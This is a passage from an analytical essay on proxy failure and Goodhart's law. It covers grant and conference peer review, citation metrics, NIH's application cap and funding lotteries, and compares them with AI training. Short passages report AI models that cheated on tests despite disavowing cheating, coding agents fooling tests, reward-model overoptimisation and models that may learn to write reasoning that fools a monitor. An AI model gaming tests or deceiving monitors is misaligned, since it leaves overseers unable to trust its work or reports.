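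Range restriction may not explain all of Pier's result. Erosheva and colleagues picked the top applications using the same scores whose agreement they then measured, which lowers the estimate more than using new reviewers' scores would. In Pier's study, new reviewers scored applications that had passed an earlier panel. If quality and error are both normally distributed, picking the top 18% on three reviewers' scores would cut the reliability of a new reviewer only from 0.34 to about 0.21. Pier's estimate was zero, with an upper confidence limit of 0.14. This difference is weak evidence because the study had only 25 applications, but a later experiment also found low agreement, even though NIH had rejected half of the 48 proposals it used. In that experiment, 412 scientists each reviewed three proposals.

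Agreement also varies between funders. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found very high agreement in a European fellowship scheme and suggested that the proposals' high quality was part of the reason. But if nearly every proposal gets a high score, reviewers' scores will be close together even when they would rank the proposals differently. Nobody has found a simple cause of disagreement that a funder could remove. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) examined 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders and found that most of the factors tested, such as reviewers' experience and expertise, had little or no effect.

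### Two committees, one conference

In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS organisers sent a random tenth of all submissions to two independent committees. Sampling from all submissions avoided range restriction. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) compares the results.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
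| Papers on which the committees disagreed (%) | 25.9 | 23.0 |
| Disagreement if both had decided at random (%) | 37.5 | 35.1 |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected (%) | 49.5 | 50.6 |

About half the list of accepted papers would have changed if the organisers had run the process again. The committees did much better than chance, since random decisions in 2021 would have changed about 77% of the list. Many disagreements were also mild. When the organisers asked the people in charge of the disputed papers, 48% of the answers described the paper as borderline.

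The experiment may have increased disagreement because authors saw both sets of reviews, and some replied carefully only to the more favourable set, although the organisers had told them to treat the two separately. *The Review Lottery* (2026) checks the result without duplicate papers. It uses ordinary reviews from another conference, ICLR, to estimate the noise and simulates two committees. With three reviewers per paper, the simulated disagreement matches the 2021 figure.

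The same amount of noise can produce both "good" reliability and a list of choices that is half arbitrary. The table below shows the share of one panel's choices that a second panel of the same size would also fund. The estimates start from the NIH reliability of 0.34 for one reviewer and assume normal distributions.

| Reviewers per proposal | Reliability | If 20% win funding | If 10% win funding |
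|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | 0.61 | 50% | 40% |
| 10 | 0.84 | 68% | 60% |

Three reviewers per proposal and a 20% success rate produce about the same result as the NeurIPS experiment. Even ten reviewers, which few funders could afford, would leave a third of the funded proposals to chance. A stricter cut-off makes the choice more arbitrary, because more of the decisions are between proposals that are nearly equal. At NeurIPS in 2021, one committee picked 29 of the duplicated papers for special presentation and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

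Some of this noise is honest difference of opinion. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, split each score into three parts in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021): one shared by all reviewers of a paper, one for how harshly that reviewer scored in general, and a remainder. After they removed the harshness, the other two parts were almost exactly equal, so about half of a typical score was one reviewer's own view of the paper. They warn against simply trying to reduce that half. Two committees that accepted papers by the length of their reference lists would agree perfectly but choose badly. If a process must make errors, varied errors at least do not exclude the same kind of paper every time.

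### Do better scores predict better research?

Researchers have tested whether reviewers' scores are accurate, and not just consistent, by comparing them with the later results of the research. In 2015, Danielle Li and Leila Agha made this comparison for over 130,000 grants that NIH had funded between 1980 and 2008. NIH ranks applications by percentile, with 0 the best. A score about ten percentile points worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer patents that built on the research. These figures control for the applicant's publications, previous grants and institution, so the reviewers apparently saw something in the proposal that was not on the CV.

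Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, objected that an earlier analysis included many grants with scores too poor to win funding today. They reanalysed the 102,740 grants in the top 20 percentiles, the range in which NIH now has to choose. In that range, scores explained only about 1% of the variation in citations. A grant with above-median citations had a better score than one with below-median citations only 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% produced no citations.

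The two analyses differ less in their findings than in their conclusions. In the reanalysis, each percentile point of worse score was still associated with 9.6 fewer citations, or about 96 for ten points, when the median grant had about 128. This average difference is large, but it explains little of the variation because citations vary so widely among grants with the same score. An applicant just below the cut-off can fairly blame luck, but an agency that funds thousands of grants still gains by following the scores. If NIH could fund only half of these grants and chose them by lottery instead of by score, their average score would be about five points worse, which corresponds to 48 fewer citations per grant.

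That estimate may be too high. Fang and colleagues point out that citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004, while competition for grants grew, so later grants tended to have both better scores and more citations. But Li and Agha also compared grants that the same committee had judged in the same year, and still found that grants with better scores tended to have more citations.

Range restriction affects this dispute too, but whether it is a problem depends on the question. A test of whether reviewers can judge research should include weak proposals, and Fang and colleagues accept that reviewers have some ability on that question. An agency that funds one application in ten needs to know whether reviewers can rank the best ones, so the narrow range reflects the task its reviewers face and should not be treated as an artefact.

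Neither analysis could include rejected applications, because an unfunded project may fail for lack of money. Accepted and rejected conference papers are easier to compare, since the research is already finished. Cortes and Lawrence traced 680 papers that NeurIPS had rejected in 2014. Review scores correlated with later citations at 0.22 among rejected papers, but at only 0.05 among accepted ones, which is indistinguishable from zero. They conclude that reviewers were good at spotting weak papers but poor at spotting strong ones. Some of the difference probably comes from range restriction again, since accepted papers all had fairly high scores. Still, one rejected paper later received more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

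### Caution about new ideas

Adding reviewers can average out random error, but not a bias that most of them share. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, looked for such a bias by running a real grant competition at an American medical school. They randomly assigned each of 142 researchers 15 of the 150 proposals to score, and hid everyone's identity. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise and to highly novel ones, though a little novelty raised a proposal's score.

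Boudreau and colleagues consider three explanations for evaluators' scores: guessing, self-interest and limited understanding. If evaluators who knew less about a subject were guessing, their scores would be more scattered but no higher or lower on average. Self-interest should have made the scores follow evaluators' interests, but they did not. The remaining explanation is limited understanding, in which experts notice more flaws in work they know well and everyone tends to misread ideas from outside the established framework.

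The evidence on expertise is stronger than the evidence on novelty because reviewers were assigned to proposals at random, whereas nobody can randomly vary a proposal's novelty without changing the rest of it. Boudreau and colleagues concede that very novel proposals may really have worse prospects on average. Even if they do, a funder might want to support some of them for the sake of the few that succeed.

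The way agencies combine scores can add to the caution. *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) examines this explanation. Agencies typically take a simple average, so a proposal that two reviewers rate 10 out of 10 and a third rates 3 averages about 7.7 and loses to one that all three rate 8. The first may be the better choice if the agency wants breakthroughs, but the average hides both the two reviewers' enthusiasm and the third's doubt. *Registered report protocol*, the plan for the Norwegian study, makes the related point that some disagreement is desirable because reviewers bring different knowledge.

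### How a narrow win grows

Luck in one grant competition does not seem to even out over a career. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared applicants with nearly identical scores who narrowly won or narrowly lost Dutch grants of €250,000 for researchers who had recently finished a doctorate. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners collected more than twice as much in other grants as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000. They were also more likely to become full professors (28% against 19%).

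The winners had not published more or better work in the meantime, at least as measured by publications, citations or h-index. Of the narrow winners, 59% applied for the next grade of grant and 26% won one, compared with 40% and 10% of the narrow losers. Part of this 16-point gap in awards arose because losers gave up. If they had applied as often as the winners and still succeeded one time in four, about 15% would have won, so discouragement would account for roughly a third of the gap. The rest would come from winners succeeding more often when they applied, perhaps because the first grant had impressed reviewers or given them time to write a stronger proposal.

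The effect seems to be smaller elsewhere. When other researchers repeated the comparison across 14 programmes at six funders in Europe and North America, 20% of narrow winners and 18% of narrow losers later won another grant from the same funder. Earlier winners applied more often, but reviewers did not score them higher. A funder could therefore help narrow losers at little cost by telling them how close they came, as Bol and colleagues suggest.

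### What applicants do to win

Applicants do respond to the competition for grants, which makes peer review more like the other cases. A funder wants good research but rewards good proposals. Kevin Gross and Carl Bergstrom (2019) modelled this competition using the economic theory of contests. In their model, researchers put effort into proposals to outdo one another, and most of that effort has no value to science once the funder has decided. When a funder can support only a few proposals, the wasted effort can be worth about as much as the research that the money pays for. If researchers also want grants for promotion or prestige, a grant programme can leave science worse off than having no programme.

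Suppose that 100 researchers each spend a month on a proposal, and that each grant pays for a year of extra research. The proposals take 100 months of work in total, however many grants are awarded. Twenty grants would fund 240 months of extra research, and ten would fund 120. Some of the work on proposals is useful, because writing a proposal can improve a plan, but the applicants would probably not have chosen to spend the whole month that way.

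Noisy review also favours researchers who submit many applications. If each application has an independent 10% chance of success, a researcher who sends six has a 47% chance of at least one grant, and one who sends 40 has a chance of over 98%. Writing 40 proposals used to be nearly impossible, but language models have made it much easier. Almeida (2026) reports in *NIH Just Capped Grant Applications at Six Per Year* that NIH's notice mentions an investigator who submitted more than 40 applications in a single round.

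NIH responded by limiting how many applications a principal investigator can submit. For due dates from 25 September 2025, it accepts at most six new, renewal, resubmitted or revised applications a year from each investigator, including those who share the role, according to University of Maryland, Baltimore's *NOT-OD-25-132*. Only training grants and conference grants are exempt. Applications from earlier in 2025 did not count, according to Ohio State University, so 2026 is the first full year of the cap. NIH also does not consider an application original if AI substantially developed it. To apply this rule, UCSF requires investigators to certify that the ideas are their own, and fabricated citations can lead to a misconduct review or the loss of the grant (*NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*).

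NIH can enforce the cap easily by counting applications, but the ban on AI depends mostly on applicants' honesty, because nobody can reliably tell how much of a polished proposal a machine wrote. The cap also doesn't affect the content of the six applications still allowed. *The AI Grant Writing Paradox* (Griffin, 2026) cites a February 2026 report in *Nature* that proposals written with AI help won NIH funding more often, but were less novel and more similar to projects that NIH had already funded. If reviewers do mark down unusual ideas, a tool that steers applicants towards familiar ones would raise scores while working against the funder's aims, which would be an ordinary case of proxy failure. But both Griffin and Almeida were writing for a company that sells grant software, and researchers who use AI may differ from others in ways that affect their success.

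### Drawing lots and reviewing rivals

If reviewers can barely rank the best proposals, a funder could choose among them at random. *Research Funding* argues for a modified lottery of this kind, in which reviewers only identify the proposals that deserve money. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has allocated its Explorer Grants this way for over a decade. In the contest model, a partial lottery saves applicants effort, because polishing a proposal beyond the threshold does not improve its chance of being funded.

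Early evidence gives that prediction little support. In a 2020 survey of Explorer Grant applicants, 63% found the lottery acceptable for those grants, but most said it had not changed how long they spent on their application. They still had to pass the threshold, and presumably did not know how much work that would take. Only 39% of those invited replied, and applicants' recollections are weak evidence of hours worked. A lottery could also weaken cumulative advantage if later committees knew that a narrow winner had won by chance and gave the grant less weight.

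Another proposal deals with the shortage of reviewers by making applicants review one another, so that the number of reviewers grows with the number of proposals. In a trial at the European Southern Observatory, applicants agreed with one another about as well as the usual reviewers did before their panels met. But applicants may mark down their rivals. In 2009 Michael Merrifield and Donald Saari proposed a safeguard for allocating telescope time, in which applicants improve their own chances by ranking proposals much as the other reviewers do. The US National Science Foundation later tried a version of it. The safeguard discourages applicants from marking down rivals, but it introduces a new proxy, agreement with the majority. A reviewer who sees promise in an unusual proposal would then do better not to rank it highly.

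### Noise, bias and the five conditions

Peer review meets the first two conditions of the five-part test. A reviewer's score differs from the value of the research, and money and publication depend on the score.

The third condition hardly applies. NIH's percentiles rank applications against each other, so they cannot rise overall, however hard everyone tries. Noise did not grow with competition either. Submissions to NeurIPS increased more than fivefold between the 2014 and 2021 experiments, but the committees disagreed about as much in both years.

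On the fourth condition, citations and patents are an imperfect independent measure of results, and they show that scores predict results only weakly near the top. Nobody has shown that scores predicted results better before competition became so intense. Scores might have become less predictive for proposals written with AI help, holding up while novelty falls, but the evidence so far is second-hand. The fifth condition requires ruling out other causes, but here they are the main explanation. Reviewers honestly disagree, have a limited understanding of new ideas, and find it difficult to rank proposals that are all good.

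Whether peer review still counts as an example of the pattern depends on how broadly the pattern is defined. Selecting on a noisy score also selects for luck. This is the regressional effect, one of Manheim and Garrabrant's four mechanisms. On their definition, every grant panel is an example, but so is every hiring decision and school exam, because no measure is exact. The pattern then explains very little about research in particular. A narrower definition, in which pressure must make the proxy worse, excludes most of the failures of peer review. The bias against novelty is neither a regressional effect nor gaming, since reviewers in the medical-school experiment showed it without being rewarded for it.

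The choice of definition matters because the remedies differ. Rules against gaming, such as NIH's cap on applications, reduce the number of proposals but don't make reviewers agree about the rest. To deal with noise, an agency needs more reviewers per proposal, a higher success rate or an open lottery near the cut-off. None of these measures would help a strange idea that every reviewer misreads in the same way.

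## What the cases share and how far the explanation reaches

The table applies the five-part test to the eight cases. "No" means that somebody looked and found that the case fails that part of the test, and "unknown" means that nobody has good enough evidence.

| Case | Goal and proxy differ | Reward depends on proxy | Proxy rises under pressure | Goal falls or stops following | Evidence excludes rivals |
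|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game agents and reward models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but unknown for goblins | Yes |
| Coding agents | Mostly | Yes, in training | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Machine-learning leaderboards | Yes, but disputed for Chatbot Arena | Yes | Yes | No for ImageNet, partly for leaked tests | Partly |
| Publication counts | In some countries | Yes | Mostly | No in Australia and Norway, unknown elsewhere | No |
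| Citations and impact factors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Statistical significance | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Mostly |
| Paper mills and machine-written papers | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes for fabricated papers, unknown for machine-written ones | Partly |
| Grant and conference review | Yes | Yes | No | Unknown | No |

Almost any institution that counts things would get a "yes" in the first two columns, so the cases differ mainly in the last two. The evidence there is strongest where someone could change only the pressure, as when researchers picked the best of ten answers and then the best of 60,000, or when journals accepted some studies before anyone knew the results. It is weakest where a government changed the rules for a whole country at once. The table therefore partly reflects how easy each case is to study, and citations, marked "partly", may involve more harm than the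 boat in a computer game, marked "yes".

### One mechanism for rats, brains and journals

In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) argue that a single mechanism produces such failures in machine learning, academia, economics and ecology. The four authors (two neuroscientists, an economist and an ecologist) met almost weekly for over three years before they were confident that they were all talking about the same thing.

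In their terms, a *regulator* pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting *agents* according to a proxy. A funder is a regulator and researchers are its agents, but regulators and agents don't have to be people. In addiction, the regulator is the brain system that prioritises behaviours, the agents are competing habits, and the proxy is dopamine, a chemical that helps the brain estimate value. A drug raises dopamine directly, so the habit of taking it crowds out the others, and as with the peacock's tail, this can happen without anyone cheating.

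The pressure arises when the proxy has consequences for the agents and the system is complex enough that some actions raise the proxy without helping the goal, or help the goal without raising the proxy. For a laboratory judged by its paper count, a good new experiment raises the count and helps the goal. Splitting a finished study into two papers raises only the count, and rechecking last year's result improves only reliability. Rewarding the count moves time from rechecking to splitting. John and colleagues expect more complex systems to fail more often, but say that nobody has rigorously tested this.

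Pressure does not guarantee failure. They describe several things that can hold it back:

- Agents may be unable to raise the proxy without achieving the goal.
- The proxy may inflate for everyone and still rank them correctly.
- Agents may care about the goal for its own sake.
- The regulator may be able to tolerate a looser link between proxy and goal.
- The regulator may itself face selection.

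They put most weight on selection of the regulator. A company that pays its sales staff per phone call will get short, useless calls, but if profits fall far enough, it has to change the rule or go bankrupt. They contrast this with a probably invented story about a Soviet factory that made millions of flimsy nails when planners counted nails, and one huge nail when they weighed the output.

A university faces less of this discipline. It rarely closes because its papers are unreliable, and the bodies that fund and rank it often use the same counts. Lasting proxy failure should therefore be more common in research than in business. The cases give this only modest support, because paper-counting formulas are subject to little discipline from above, yet there is still no good evidence that they made research worse.

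The article shows resemblances between cases better than it shows damage. Its main table lists more than 20 examples, from monetary policy to marsupial births. The last column, headed "Failure claim", cites people who have claimed a failure, without checking rival causes. Science is one of the examples, with publication metrics as the proxy. The article also says that Hanoi's rat population surged when the bounty ended, although the records Vann found are not enough to confirm this.

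### Outsiders who profit, and proxies that hold up

Milind Watve, an independent researcher in India, complains in one of the 20 commentaries the journal printed that John and colleagues barely discuss academia, where he says proxy failure has gone further than anything they describe. He identifies three advanced forms. In *proxy complementarity*, several parties gain from the same rising number. Authors want to publish in journals with high impact factors, journals want the citations, and funders avoid the work of reading. In *proxy exploitation*, outsiders profit from a proxy that others have to pursue, as publishers do when they charge authors more to publish in a prestigious journal. A *predatory proxy* replaces the goal, so that a field counts its grants and papers as success.

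Watve gives type 2 diabetes as an example of a field that mistakes activity for progress. But a field can also fail because its problem is hard, and a shortage of cures is consistent with both explanations. The point about complementarity is stronger because it explains why the people best placed to correct a metric may not want to.

Kapeller, Puehringer and colleagues (2024) object that proxies can serve people badly without getting any worse. For example, a publisher's profit normally indicates how well it serves its customers, but academic publishers get manuscripts and reviews free and hold exclusive rights to the results, which helps them earn margins of 20% to 40%. Profit was therefore a poor measure of academic publishers' usefulness from the start. Public attention is also a poor measure of a scientist's benefit to society, since eugenicists had a huge audience in the 1920s. Kapeller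 and colleagues add that the journal's own impact factor would fall if the citation database counted commentaries like theirs as full articles.

Bruce Burns, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, points to proxies that keep working. People constantly use an easy question as a proxy for a hard one. A doctor can decide how to treat a suspected heart attack by asking at most three yes-or-no questions, and the rule does not get worse with use. Burns suggests that the rule keeps working because the doctor and the hospital want the same thing, and that the way to prevent proxy failure may be to share aims rather than to find a better proxy.

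The heart attack rule also differs from a publication count in that the doctor earns nothing extra for answering "yes". If the hospital paid a bonus for each heart attack diagnosed, the rule might become less reliable even among doctors who cared about their patients. Most scientists presumably want true results too, yet economists' p-values still bunch just below the significance threshold. Shared aims probably help, but we can't tell how much from the heart attack rule, because the doctors who use it also have no reward for giving a particular answer.

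In their reply, John and colleagues separate *open* failure, in which a proxy is poor for reasons unrelated to anyone optimising it, from *closed* failure, in which optimisation makes it worse. They say the two can need opposite remedies, because relying more on the proxy may help with an open failure but will tend to aggravate a closed one. The decline of the h-index in physics was mostly an open failure, since it came mainly from large collaborations. References hidden in white type are a closed failure, and giving citations more weight would encourage them. Replying to Burns, John and colleagues doubt that rules of thumb belong in the theory, which they restrict to proxies that can be expressed as a single number. They agree that regulators should build on shared aims where these exist, but add that there are some jobs nobody will do for their own sake.

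### When the metric becomes the aim

A researcher may chase citations because a job depends on them, or may have come to care about citations directly. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls the second *value capture*. Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, defines it by three conditions:

1. A person or group has values that are rich or subtle, or that are still forming.
2. Their surroundings offer a simplified version of those values, often a number.
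3. The simplified version, unaltered, comes to dominate their decisions in that area.

Nguyen's main example of value capture is a magazine's ranking of American law schools. The schools had to pursue a higher rank because donors and applicants deserted those that fell. This is an ordinary perverse incentive, and the administrators' values may not have changed. Most applicants, however, seemed to want the highest-ranked school for its own sake, and stopped asking what kind of lawyer they hoped to become. Someone who uses a step counter but checks every few months whether it is making them healthier is not captured, because they would stop using it if it weren't.

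Nguyen expects a subtler version, called *application capture*, among academics. A scholar still sincerely says the aim is truth and understanding, but decides whether an article succeeded by looking up its citations. 99% Invisible's *The Score* retells the opening story of Nguyen's latest book, in which a philosopher came to assume that success meant climbing the rankings, lost all joy in the work and nearly left the profession.

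Value capture can happen without a reward, so the five-part test would miss some cases of it. The United Nations attached no prize to its Human Development Index and published it with prominent warnings about oversimplification, yet governments competed to rise in it. Capture also removes one of the restraints that John and colleagues rely on, because a researcher whose own aim has become raising the count has no separate wish to do good work that could limit how far they pursue it.

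Capture and incentive are hard to tell apart from behaviour alone. The Italian evidence favours incentive, because self-citation rose mainly among scientists who still had a promotion to win. If the new thresholds had changed what everyone valued, it would have risen as much among full professors. Norway fits capture better, since departments circulated individual scores although little money depended on them, but a head of department might have done this simply to please a dean.

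### How AI training differs from research

In AI training, an algorithm adjusts one model, and every copy of that model inherits the result, which is how nearly all the stories in one experiment could share an opening line. Research has many optimisers, who differ in skill, scruples and how badly they need a job. Hiring then selects among them, so careless methods can spread even if nobody prefers them. Zeb Kurth-Nelson of Google DeepMind and colleagues argue in another commentary that a varied population guards against proxy failure, because different agents pursue different approximations to the goal. This may be why no research case looks as bad as the boat, since a measure does less damage if half of all scientists ignore it.

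A model can pass its best point after a hundred or so training steps, and the developer can return to an earlier version, but a university that regrets a bonus scheme cannot restore its staff's old habits. Research moves slowly, which gives people time to notice a problem but also makes the cause harder to identify. Norway's publication points, for example, rose over eight years in which budgets also grew.

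Developers often have an independent measure, such as the boat's position or a gold model's score. The nearest equivalents in research are replications and blind rereading by experts, which cost far more and arrive years later. Evaluating research is also difficult partly because nobody fully agrees on the goal. José-Miguel Fernández-Dols, a psychologist in Madrid, argues in a commentary that no measure can faithfully represent an abstract goal such as justice, so blaming the measure is a mistake. In his view, institutions keep such measures because the measures sustain an illusion of accomplishment. John and colleagues answer that an imperfect measure can sustain an institution's authority and still approximate something worth having.

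Both points apply to research, but to different parts of it. Reliability is concrete enough to check, since somebody can repeat the experiment, while significance is much more like justice. The research case that comes closest to passing the whole test concerns reliability, which may reflect what scientists know how to check more than where the harm is. The same divide exists in AI, where developers can tell whether a boat is racing but disagree about what Chatbot Arena should reward.

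Norms influence both people and models, but unreliably. Most researchers disapproved of coercive editors, yet more than half would pad their references to satisfy one. The models METR tested disavowed cheating but cheated anyway. In another study, firmer rules reduced cheating. Fernández-Dols reports an experiment in which people misreported coin flips when the instructions seemed arbitrary, but not when they were clear and fair. If that holds outside the laboratory, scientists who think a metric is silly will feel freer to game it.

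A developer who trains a coding agent does not want it to fool the tests, because customers will find the faults, whereas a university that counts papers benefits when the count rises, whatever the papers contain. The developer's interest changes once a score becomes public, because a company that enters a specially tuned model on a leaderboard gains from a flattering result, as an editor gains from an inflated impact factor. Watve's complementarity therefore applies to journals and to AI companies' publicity, but hardly at all to the companies' internal training.

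### Does the pattern explain too much?

John and colleagues worried early on that "trying to explain everything would end up explaining nothing". They hold that a proxy drifts from its goal unless something holds it back, a claim that can be made to fit either outcome. ImageNet's test set survived a decade of use, and a defender could say that something held it back. If it had failed, the same defender could have pointed to the pressure. Whether a system has failed also depends on which goal is chosen, since a cancer cell succeeds at growing while its host dies. In their reply, John and colleagues accept that one can always find some goal by which a system has not failed.

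An account this flexible earns its keep only if it predicts differences between cases. Three predictions seem fair:

1. Stronger stakes bring more distortion.
2. Effort leaves the work that nobody measures.
3. Changing the measure changes behaviour.

The prediction that higher stakes lead to more gaming fits the evidence well within a single system but poorly between countries. Within single systems, the gold score eventually fell as researchers optimised the proxy harder, and self-citation rose most among the Italian academics with the most to gain. But authors in countries that pay cash for papers do not exaggerate their results more than authors elsewhere, and Norway's output rose greatly even though its payments were small.

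A model by one of the four authors suggests a reason. Braganza (2018), in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, simulates people who compete on a proxy while also caring somewhat about the goal. If θ is the angle between the directions that raise the proxy and the goal, the proxy's information about the goal is

i = cos θ.

When the angle between the proxy and the goal is 60 degrees, someone who works purely for the proxy still does half as much for the goal as someone who works purely for the goal. At 90 degrees they do nothing for it, and at 120 degrees they harm it. Despite the paper's title, corruption in the model settles at a level short of total. That level depends on the angle and on how much people care about the goal, while competition mainly affects how strongly the system is pushed towards it. Two countries with very different bonuses could then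 end up with similar levels of corruption. That would save the theory, but nobody has measured the angle or how much people care about the goal in a real university system, and Braganza warns that any single study of such a system is hard to interpret on its own.

Effort clearly moves towards whatever is measured. British academics submitted more articles and fewer books, Indonesians turned to conference papers, and GPT-6 Astra's code did far better on functional tests than on security tests. The evidence that unmeasured work shrank is weaker. Australia's share of papers in the most cited journals also grew, though more slowly than its share in the least cited. The prediction that unmeasured work will shrink assumes that people are already working near their limit, and many academics who began to publish under these schemes evidently were not.

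The strongest evidence for the theory comes from cases where the measure was changed. In psychology, positive findings were far less common when journals accepted studies before the results were known. When a database dropped some of the journals on a broker's list, the broker replaced them. Adding a few white lines to the scene stopped a robot hand from appearing to grasp objects it wasn't holding. China is harder for the theory to explain, because its output did not fall after the government banned bonuses for papers, although universities may have kept rewarding papers in other ways.

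ImageNet alone is enough to refute Strathern's version of Goodhart's law, in which every measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The cases are consistent with a weaker version, in which the form of a reward affects how people respond to it, but the size of the reward is a poor predictor of the damage.

### Rival explanations

The rival explanation that scientists themselves seem to mention most is the scarcity of jobs. Scarcity makes scientists compete, but it doesn't determine how they compete. Where no metric exists, candidates compete for the favour of senior professors. Psychologists who submit Registered Reports face the same job market as their colleagues and publish far fewer positive results, so publication rules matter even when scarcity is much the same. Scarcity better explains the problems of grant competitions, where a lower success rate makes the choice more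 arbitrary even if every applicant is honest.

Publishers' business models may also explain some of the failures. Mark Neff, in Issues in Science and Technology's *How Academic Science Gave Its Soul to the Publishing Industry* (2020), traces the problem to a 1945 proposal by Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, that government pay for science while scientists choose their own topics and judge one another's work. Neff argues that this self-government was meant to protect free inquiry but also came to serve publishers. The business model helps to explain why weak papers have so many outlets, since a journal that charges authors earns money from each acceptance. It explains much less about why journals favour statistically significant results. Psychology journals already printed almost nothing but positive results in 1959, decades before online journals began charging authors.

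Weak enforcement fits fabrication well, as the contrast between RNA subfields suggested, but it does not explain formulaic papers that break no rule. Noise explains most of the disagreement between grant panels and some of the exaggeration in small studies, but it cannot make p-values cluster just below the significance threshold.

Unlike the other rival explanations, disagreement about what good research is affects whether there was a failure at all. If experts disagree as much as the NeurIPS reviewers did, a metric that differs from one expert's judgement may match another's. Someone who says that publication counts have ruined a field should be able to say which papers would have been better and by whose standard.

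These explanations often work together. A paper mill needs hospitals that count papers, journals that will print them and penalties too weak to deter it. Removing any one of these conditions would probably reduce the trade.

### Remedies in the two fields

AI developers hide tests to discourage gaming. Kaggle's private scores kept contestants fairly honest, and hidden tests exposed programs whose parts did not work together. David Haig, a biologist at Harvard, suggests in a commentary that people may also strive harder for excellence when they do not know how others will judge them. But a job applicant, unlike a coding agent, has a right to know the criteria, and secret criteria would bring back the favouritism that metrics were supposed to prevent. Research evaluators can more easily conceal which work they will check than the criteria they will use.

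Random audits do this, and they need not be frequent if the penalties are heavy. In the earlier example, a doctor who paid $1,000 for a paper to win a $10,000 promotion risked losing only the promotion. Suppose that a detected buyer also loses a job worth $50,000. With a chance p of detection, the average gain is

10,000(1 − p) − 1,000 − 50,000p = 9,000 − 60,000p,

which is negative once p exceeds 15%, instead of 90%. Heavier penalties make mistakes costlier too, so the auditors would need much better evidence than a language model's suspicion.

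Several measures are harder to game than one, unless the same trick raises them all. In Italy, self-citation could raise both the citation count and the h-index. Combining reward models reduced overoptimisation in experiments. John and colleagues point out that any consistent ranking based on several measures reduces them to a single score, which people can then optimise. They accept that combining measures still helps, because the measures' weaknesses partly offset one another. Kurth-Nelson goes further and suggests that separate teams pursue different proxies. The equivalent in research would be funders that deliberately reward different things.

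Economists' models imply that rewards should be weaker when a proxy omits something important. A developer can achieve this by stopping training early, but universities find it harder to act alone. John and colleagues recall that when Princeton tried to halt grade inflation, no other university followed, students began to rank it lower, and it gave up. A department that ignores citations may fare no better if its graduates have to apply elsewhere. Limits that apply to everyone, such as Britain's cap on the number of outputs it assesses, avoid this problem. None of these measures would have much effect on a researcher who has already adopted the metric as a personal aim.

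Judging a study before anyone knows its results has no close equivalent in AI training. This works in research because a well-designed experiment is worth publishing whatever the result. But a user who asks for a program wants one that runs, so a good plan is of little use if the program is broken. Developers could reward a model's reasoning instead of its output, but models may then learn to write reasoning that scores well with the monitor.

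Lotteries might help in both research funding and language models. Choosing at random among proposals near the funding cut-off should reduce the reward for polishing them, though most of the New Zealand applicants surveyed reported spending as long on their proposals as before. Random selection could also help a language model, at least in theory. In the worked example of best-of-n sampling, the answer with the highest proxy score out of 60,000 had a gold score of 0.66. Picking at random from the top tenth of answers by proxy score gives a KL divergence of log 10, or about 2.3, and, if the same curve applies, a gold score of about 0.94.
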